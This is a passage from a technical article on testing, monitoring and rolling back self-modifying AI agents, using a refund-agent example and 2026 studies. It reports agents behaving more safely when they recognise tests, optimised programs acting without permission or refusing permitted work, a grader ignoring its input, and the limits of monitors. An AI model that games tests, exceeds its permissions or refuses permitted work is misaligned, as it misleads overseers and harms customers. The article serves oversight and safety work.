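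A safety limit requires a non-inferiority version of the test, which starts by assuming that the candidate is worse by at least the limit ε. One way to do this is to multiply E by 1 + λ(d + ε) after every case, where d is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 when the versions agree. If that assumption is true, E again has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

Cases where the versions agree now count as evidence that the candidate is safe enough. With λ = 0.5 and a two-point limit, each agreement multiplies E by 1.01, so a candidate that never differs from the incumbent passes after 302 cases. Each loss roughly halves E and takes about 68 more agreements to offset. ZayxShawn's experiments do not cover this version of the test. A team that uses it should still test each type of harm separately, against both the original and the incumbent.

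### When guaranteed gains add up

PACE makes no promise about a whole series of changes. Cai and colleagues prove one for their strict acceptance rule, described in the previous section. Let Z be the share of tasks the incumbent fails. Let L be what the candidate's improvement on those tasks adds to the overall score, and let δ be the largest average change allowed on the tasks the incumbent already handles. The overall score is certain to rise if

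L > (1 − Z)δ.

Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks. A candidate improves on those tasks enough to raise the overall score by three points, and its average score on the other 90% differs from the agent's by at most two points. In the worst case, that average falls by two points and the overall score still rises by 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2 points, before subtracting the allowance for measurement error.

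The main result is that, over a series of changes, the final version is better than the first by at least the sum of these guaranteed minimum gains, with a probability chosen in advance. This holds even though each change depends on earlier ones. However, the mix of tasks and the scoring must stay the same, and the team needs new reference data after each accepted change. The chances of error at each step must also add up to no more than the total allowed. For example, a 5% total split evenly over 50 steps allows a 0.1% chance of error per step.

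The guarantee rules out gradual decline in the overall score, but some types of harm could still gradually increase. Cai and colleagues extend the theory to groups of tasks, but applying it requires reliable measurements for each group.

The conditions are also hard to meet. In an experiment on programming tasks, three methods each generated 96 proposed changes. In a separate check, 26% to 39% of them appeared to meet the target for improvement, with wide uncertainty. The acceptance rule, which used 48 validation tasks at a time, approved two of the 288. Further runs confirmed that at least one rejected change was a real improvement. Improvements become harder to confirm as the agent gets better, because the remaining gains are smaller. In the worst case, halving the gap to a perfect score at least doubles the minimum number of runs needed to confirm a gain.

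### Choosing how to protect the test set

A team with a few hundred cases has four practical ways to slow adaptive overfitting:

| Option | What the team does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed reserve set | Keeps some cases out of routine decisions and uses them only for occasional checks | Each use reveals something, so the reserve also wears out |
| Limit on looks | Fixes how many candidates it will test before replacing the cases | Does little if every look reveals detailed scores |
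| Pass or fail only | Gives the system and its developers no scores or failed cases | Makes failures hard to diagnose |
| Fresh cases | Draws new cases for each decision | Someone has to write and label them |

Fresh cases are the most reliable option, because a candidate cannot have adapted to cases that did not yet exist. Wei and colleagues argue that keeping the old cases secret and correcting for the number of comparisons is no substitute for fresh cases, unless the team uses statistics designed for adaptive testing. The correction by Feng, Pennello and colleagues qualifies because it counts every candidate that the results could have led to.

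Even with fresh cases, a long series of decisions needs some correction for chance. Wei and colleagues give a rule for T rounds with up to K candidates each, m fresh cases per round and a total error rate of δ. The team accepts a candidate only if its measured gain is larger than

√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m).

With 400 fresh cases and δ = 5%, the rule requires a gain of 12 points for a single comparison and 20 points for each of 200 comparisons. The correction for 200 comparisons is modest, but the rule needs a lot of data in either case, partly because it doesn't account for how often two versions agree. It also tests only the average over all tasks, so it can't protect against a specific type of harm.

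Safety testing also requires many fresh cases. In the refund example, showing that a candidate met the 3.3-point limit for customers who had changed banks took 89 different cases without a failure. A shop that tests one candidate a month would need 1,068 new cases a year for this type of harm alone. It makes sense to reserve fresh cases for the most serious harms and for decisions to move the baseline, and to reuse the frozen set for the rest.

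A sealed reserve takes fewer resources and can show whether the frozen set is becoming less reliable with repeated use. Suppose the original version scores 96% on the frozen set and 95% on the reserve, while the latest version scores 98% and 94%. The reserve was slightly harder from the start, but the gap has grown from one point to four. The two-point gain on the frozen set is probably due to overfitting, and the agent may have become worse. If the sets are small, chance could also explain the wider gap.

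The reserve is useful when a team picks the best of many earlier versions. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), from a clinical AI group at Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH CLAI), describes a system that rewrote its own prompts to detect symptoms in medical records. The system's sensitivity swung between 100% and zero from one round to the next. Adding an agent to steer the process made this worse, while choosing the best earlier version afterwards prevented the failures. But the highest of many scores is usually partly luck, so the team should confirm its choice on the reserve.

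Telling the system only whether it passed or failed conflicts with finding the cause of a failure. The shop had to examine the 20 cases of customers who had changed banks to trace the misdirected refunds to changes A and B. If it then rewrites change B with those cases in mind, it can keep them as protected cases, but it needs new cases of the same type to test whether the repair worked. The system needs only a general description of the fault, such as "paid an outdated account", not the cases that revealed it.

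## What the shadow test misses, and what monitoring and rollback add

A candidate can pass a shadow test and still cause harm. Zhang and colleagues provide the best measurement of how often this happens. They tried four defences on the 43 pairs of changes that had failed together. Two of the defences work before activation. SHE retests the whole harness, and HarnessLens tests selectively. A third checks every action just before it takes effect, and the fourth, the researchers' own monitor, does this only when certain parts of the harness are active together.

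| Defence | Failures left, out of 43 | Test runs per change | Actions checked in use | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHE | 12 | 260 to 1,200 | None | 77 to 138 seconds |
| HarnessLens | 14 | 114 to 320 | None | 17 to 34 seconds |
| Check every action | 1 | None | All | 81 to 140 seconds |
| Researchers' monitor | 3 | 82 to 185 | 20% to 34% | 20 to 33 seconds |

Across all three benchmarks, SHE caught 72% of the failures, with a 95% interval from about 57% to 83%. The true uncertainty is larger because the 22 AgentDojo failures all involve the same tool, so the difference between 12 and 14 is no reason to prefer SHE to HarnessLens. The difference in usefulness was clearer. On Agent Security Bench, the agent completed 61% of its tasks with SHE, 50% with HarnessLens and 63% with the monitor.

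### How closely SHE resembles a shadow test

Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026) designed SHE to make agents safer, not to catch bad combinations of changes. In each round, the agent attempts the same 15 tasks, twice under ordinary conditions and twice under each of five kinds of attack. A language model reads the failures and drafts small edits to the system prompt, safety rules, safety memory or tool policy. SHE adds these edits to the best harness so far and scores the complete result. It keeps the new version only if the safety score rises and the usefulness score does not fall.

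This is like a shadow test in that the complete candidate takes a fixed test with fixed graders, and the incumbent stays if the candidate fails. The main difference is that the edits are meant to fix failures on the same 15 tasks used in the test, so a candidate can pass by fitting those tasks. Qu and colleagues checked for this on 185 other tasks, but too late to block any edits. Successful attacks on those tasks fell from 8.6% to 5.5%, so the edits had done more than fit the original 15.

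SHE's acceptance rule also differs from a safety-regression threshold. It uses one overall safety score, so a gain on one type of harm can offset a loss on another. It would reject a useful new tool that left safety unchanged. A shadow test with separate limits for each type of harm might catch more than 72% of failures, or less if its cases were poorly chosen.

*Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessLens, which saves runs by choosing different tasks for each change. A model picks at least five tasks, including some linked to the failures that prompted the change and some that might reveal damage. Both versions run on these tasks. If the change looks good, they run again on a second batch, made up mostly of unused tasks. A model that picks tasks by expected effects can easily leave out those that would reveal an interaction between combined changes,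 because interactions are often unexpected.

### What a passing candidate can still get wrong

Most simply, a shadow test misses an interaction when none of its cases triggers it. According to the earlier coverage calculation, this is likely when cases are chosen at random. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw such gaps in an experiment where language models repeatedly rewrote programs that check permissions. In one part of the study, all 48 final programs passed the current tests, but when the researchers combined events in new ways, three acted without permission and only 43 were fully correct.

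A test also misses any property that nobody measures, as OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o missed sycophancy. This gap is harder to notice when a grader appears to measure a property but its score doesn't depend on it. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, found such a grader on their company's platform, where a language model scored the diversity of training data before each training run. Its prompt included an instruction to lower the score if a few tasks dominated the data. In the deployed setting, it gave the same score, 0.250, in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data was. It still gave 0.250 when the researchers removed every mention of balance from the prompt.

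That removal is a useful test for any grader. For the refund agent, the shop could delete the account numbers from some records of failed runs and grade them again. If a grader that is supposed to check the account gives the same verdicts, it is probably ignoring the numbers. Wang and Qi advise repeating the test whenever the grading model, its prompt or the request format changes. Two larger models did respond to the imbalance, so a grader can work in one setup and fail in another. The original grader also correctly applied a more precise instruction, which capped the score when one task supplied more than half of the examples.

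Third, the shadow test can miss a small loss spread over many tasks. Tayebati and colleagues' check on their accumulated rules missed the AppWorld decline partly because it tested for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single case, while the average loss reached only 0.016, and partly because of the limited choice of sessions to replay, mentioned earlier. Averaging over all tasks would help, but it requires many tasks. Even with all 168 AppWorld tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between the two agents ran from −0.01 to +0.02, so a loss of 0.016 would have been barely detectable.

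Tayebati and colleagues' third explanation is that replay may not have recreated the cause. An agent with 70 rules has to find the relevant ones while it works. If the decline happened because that search became harder, a replayed session might not reproduce what the agent would have retrieved in live use. A shadow test has the same problem if it starts with a small, tidy memory while the live agent has months of entries.

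Conditions can also change after the test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe an agent that checks permission before every protected action. To save time, a modification makes it store the answer and check again only when the user's access token changes. The modified agent passes every test. Later, the service introduces delegated permissions, which someone else can withdraw without changing the token, and the agent keeps acting on an outdated answer.

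In their experiment, 22 of the 24 programs optimised by GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe after a change of this type, although they had passed all the initial tests. The original programs stayed correct because they still checked every time. Programs optimised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead, and those optimised by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. No test written before the service changed could have included the new rule. The team therefore has to retest when the tools and services around an agent change, even if the agent has not.

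### When the agent recognises the test

Some language models can distinguish tests from real use better than chance, and some behave more safely when they suspect a test. Comparing two versions does not remove this bias. Suppose a candidate is five points less safe than the incumbent in real use, but both versions recognise 60% of the test cases as tests and behave perfectly in those. The measured loss is then 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, so the candidate would pass a test with a two-point limit.

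A change can also make it easier for the candidate to recognise a test. If the refund agent's new order-lookup tool shows that every test customer placed their first order on the same day, the candidate has a clue that the incumbent lacks. It could look safer than the incumbent only because it behaves more carefully when it detects a test.

Realistic names, dates and tool responses make it harder for the agent to recognise a test, though nobody can be sure that every clue is gone. The shop can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar live conversations. If it confirms the account in 99% of test conversations but only 90% of matching live ones, the test result is a poor guide to live behaviour. The agent may have recognised the tests, or the gap may have another cause, but the shop should investigate before relying on the test again.

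### A monitor for combinations of changes

A monitor does not need a test case that triggers the interaction, because it can step in when the interaction occurs in live use. Zhang and colleagues' monitor stores possible interactions in a *hypergraph*. An ordinary graph links items in pairs, but a hypergraph can link three or more at once, which is necessary for harm that no pair causes. The monitor works as follows:

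1. Each version of a memory entry, prompt, skill or tool is a node.
2. A link joins nodes that may influence the same action. The link is *observed* if records show that the nodes have acted together, and *predicted* if they only seem likely to.
3. After a change, the program searches near the new node. It finds related nodes, follows existing links up to three steps from them, and proposes combinations that include the new node. A small language model discards the implausible ones, and the rest become predicted links.
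4. While the agent works, the monitor records which nodes are active for the current action. A memory entry, for example, becomes active when the agent retrieves it.
5. Once every node in a link is active, a safety checker examines the action before it takes effect and blocks it if it is unsafe. If the records confirm that the nodes acted together, a predicted link becomes an observed one, even if the action was safe.

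In the refund agent's case, the stored account from March and the instruction to skip confirmation would each be a node. When a customer asks for a refund in September, the instruction is already active. The agent retrieves the stored account, which links the two nodes, and the checker examines the transfer before the bank receives it.

The monitor can help only if the components involved are linked. It links only components of different types, so it would miss the two checkpoint skills described earlier. On AgentDojo, four failures remained when the search went two steps from the related nodes, and two remained when it went three. A fourth step caught no more failures and raised the share of actions checked from 34% to 48%.

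The shadow test also depends on the checker. The September transfer goes to an account that the customer once used, so a checker that looks only for payments to strangers would allow it. In the experiments, the checker applied the same safety criteria that the researchers used to identify failures. A checker in real use would have to recognise harms that nobody had defined so precisely, and would probably miss more than three out of 43. The comparison also left out the 18 failures that required three changes, although handling larger combinations is the main reason to use a hypergraph.

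Some harms, such as a slow decline in quality, don't come from any single action that a checker could block. A shadow test that compares averages has a better chance of catching such a decline. Checking actions also slows the agent for as long as the monitor runs, while a shadow test adds no overhead after the decision on whether to activate the change.

### Activating the candidate in stages

Giving the candidate a small share of the work first limits the harm from anything the test missed. With changes A and B both active, the shop's agent would misdirect about 21 refunds a month if it handled every conversation, but only about one if it handled 5% of them.

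Problems also take longer to appear when the share is small. At 5%, there is a 78% chance that the first week passes without a misdirected refund. At 25%, that chance falls to 30%. The shop should increase the share in steps and not treat a quiet first week as strong evidence of safety.

The waiting period at each step has to be long enough for people to notice harm that shows up late. A customer may take two weeks to notice a missing refund, so a one-week wait would end before the first complaint. OpenAI's two-day GPT-4o rollout reached every user before the company could see that something was wrong.

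Each customer should stay with the same version throughout a step. Otherwise, the candidate might store an account that the incumbent later uses, and the shop could no longer tell which version caused a problem.

The shop should also decide in advance what will trigger a return to the earlier version:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A refund goes to a stranger's account | Return at once |
| The agent pays an account that the customer has not typed or confirmed in that conversation | Hold the payment and return at once |
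| Two customers in a week report missing refunds | Return, then investigate |
| The agent completes clearly fewer refunds than the incumbent does in the same week | Stop increasing the share |

The second trigger is the most useful because it detects the cause rather than the harm. It would stop the combination of A and B at the first returning customer, even if that customer's stored account was still open. Comparing both versions in the same week also avoids attributing the effects of a seasonal rush or a bank fault to the candidate.

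The first two triggers should work automatically, because a team that has spent weeks on a candidate may be tempted to explain away the first bad payment.

### Choosing which version to restore

Keeping the incumbent when a candidate fails is not always safe, because the incumbent may fail too if the tests have improved or the rules have changed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied 14 cases in which an unsafe incumbent and both of its proposed replacements failed the tests. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14 cases, while keeping the incumbent restored it in none.

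The team should therefore return to the latest version that passes the current tests, because a version that passed older tests may no longer be safe. In another experiment, the permission rules changed after the programs had been scored. A procedure that relied on the old scores kept choosing unsafe programs in 22 of 48 histories, even after 100 rounds of edits. Every affected archive already contained a correct program, and the procedure chose one when the archive was rescored under the new rules.

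It matters which programs the team retests. In a third experiment, with 72 histories, retesting only the programs that served as starting points for new edits left 22 unsafe programs running, while retesting the programs chosen to run left none, at least on the researchers' original tests. If no version passes, the system should pause. In the shop's case, staff would handle refunds until one passes.

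Restoring an old version should not restore its old permissions. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats a rollback as a new version that needs its own authorisation. If the refund agent may pay out $5,000 a day and has already paid $4,000 that day, the restored version should have $1,000 left. If the shop has withdrawn the agent's access to a staff account, returning to last month's version must not bring that access back.

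### What rollback can and cannot restore

Rollback is most reliable when the team has kept a complete copy of the earlier version. Wang and Qi tested this with edits to an airline agent's prompt. After they restored the saved prompt, 95% of the test tasks had the same outcome as before the edit, the same rate as between two runs of the unchanged agent. They then hid the old prompt and asked a model to write a change that would undo the edit. The three attempts matched the original outcomes in 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for the unchanged agent on those tasks.

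Many changes also alter settings, files or the order in which code runs, which makes them harder to undo individually. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked a model to write changes for 600 tasks, along with instructions for saving the information needed to reverse each change and for reversing it. They tried each reversal from many starting states. Undoing a change that sets a time limit to 60 seconds, for example, requires knowing the earlier limit, or that there was none.

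Of the 600 changes, 478 improved the agent's capability, but 197 of those (41%) failed the recoverability check. All 197 would have passed a test of capability alone. The number of failures depends heavily on the tools available for undoing changes. With the original set of recovery operations, a program with full information could reverse only 48 of the 197. After the researchers added operations for files, network connections and the order of components, the model wrote working reversals for 180.

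Restoring saved copies worked even better. When other changes affected different parts of the harness, restoring a saved copy of the affected part undid the earlier change in all 300 tasks, compared with 243 for the model's own reversals. When the changes affected the same part, saved copies worked in 159 tasks and the model's own reversals in 131. Removing an old change while keeping later ones is therefore unreliable even with saved copies. In an emergency, it is safer to restore a whole version and retest later changes before adding them back.

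None of these methods can undo what the agent has already done in the outside world. In Wang and Qi's experiment, three approved prompt edits changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. About as many tasks went from failure to success as the reverse, so the average score barely moved. In real use, some customers would have received worse results, and restoring the old prompt would not correct the results they already had.

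Rollback also doesn't reverse a misdirected refund. The shop can ask the bank to recall it or pay the customer again, but these are new actions with their own costs. For this reason, Sah and colleagues exclude outside services from their recoverability check and note that irreversible effects require compensation. The shop should record which version made each payment so that staff can find and compensate every affected customer.

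Rolling back memory poses a similar problem. Restoring last week's memory removes anything harmful the candidate wrote, but also the correct account details that customers gave it. If each entry is labeled with the version that wrote it, staff can review the candidate's entries before deciding which to keep.

### Does a pass create false confidence?

One objection to shadow tests is that a pass makes people less careful. They may approve bolder changes or stop watching the system. Suppose 10% of a team's candidates contain a harmful combination. If the test catches 72% of these and never rejects a good candidate, about 3% of the candidates that pass are still harmful. If the team then becomes bolder, so that 30% of its candidates contain a harmful combination, about 11% of those that pass will be harmful, which is slightly worse than the 10% it would have had with its original caution and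 no test.

Safeguards that block harmful changes can also block good ones. In the experiments in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards halved the rate of accepted harmful changes, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. Even when a test rejects many good changes, a team can't assume that it catches nearly all the bad ones.

A shadow test is one layer of protection, and a team can measure how much it catches. The shop could plant many known harmful combinations, as in the earlier check of its evaluation set, and count how many pass. To show that the test misses at most 5% of such combinations, the shop would need to plant 59 and the test would need to catch them all. The result would still overestimate how much the test catches, because the shop can only plant combinations that somebody has thought of.

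Several layers can catch more failures than a single layer, but only if they fail for different reasons. If SHE and the monitor missed failures independently, using both would miss about 2% of the 43 failures, or fewer than one. The published totals don't show whether they missed the same failures. A shadow test and a monitor that share a grader would both miss any failure the grader can't recognise.

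Wei and colleagues therefore recommend independent safeguards for consequential actions, along with continual testing. For example, the shop's payment system, which the agent cannot alter, could reject any account the customer has not confirmed in the past 30 days. This rule would have stopped the September refund even if the test, the monitor and the reviewers had all missed the problem.

The objection is a good reason not to rely on a pass alone, but it hardly justifies skipping the test, because skipping it would not remove the harmful combinations. Whoever approves a candidate should see the test's measured catch rate and known gaps beside the result. For example, "Passed a test that caught 52 of 60 planted failures; long-term memory not tested" is much harder to mistake for a guarantee than "passed".
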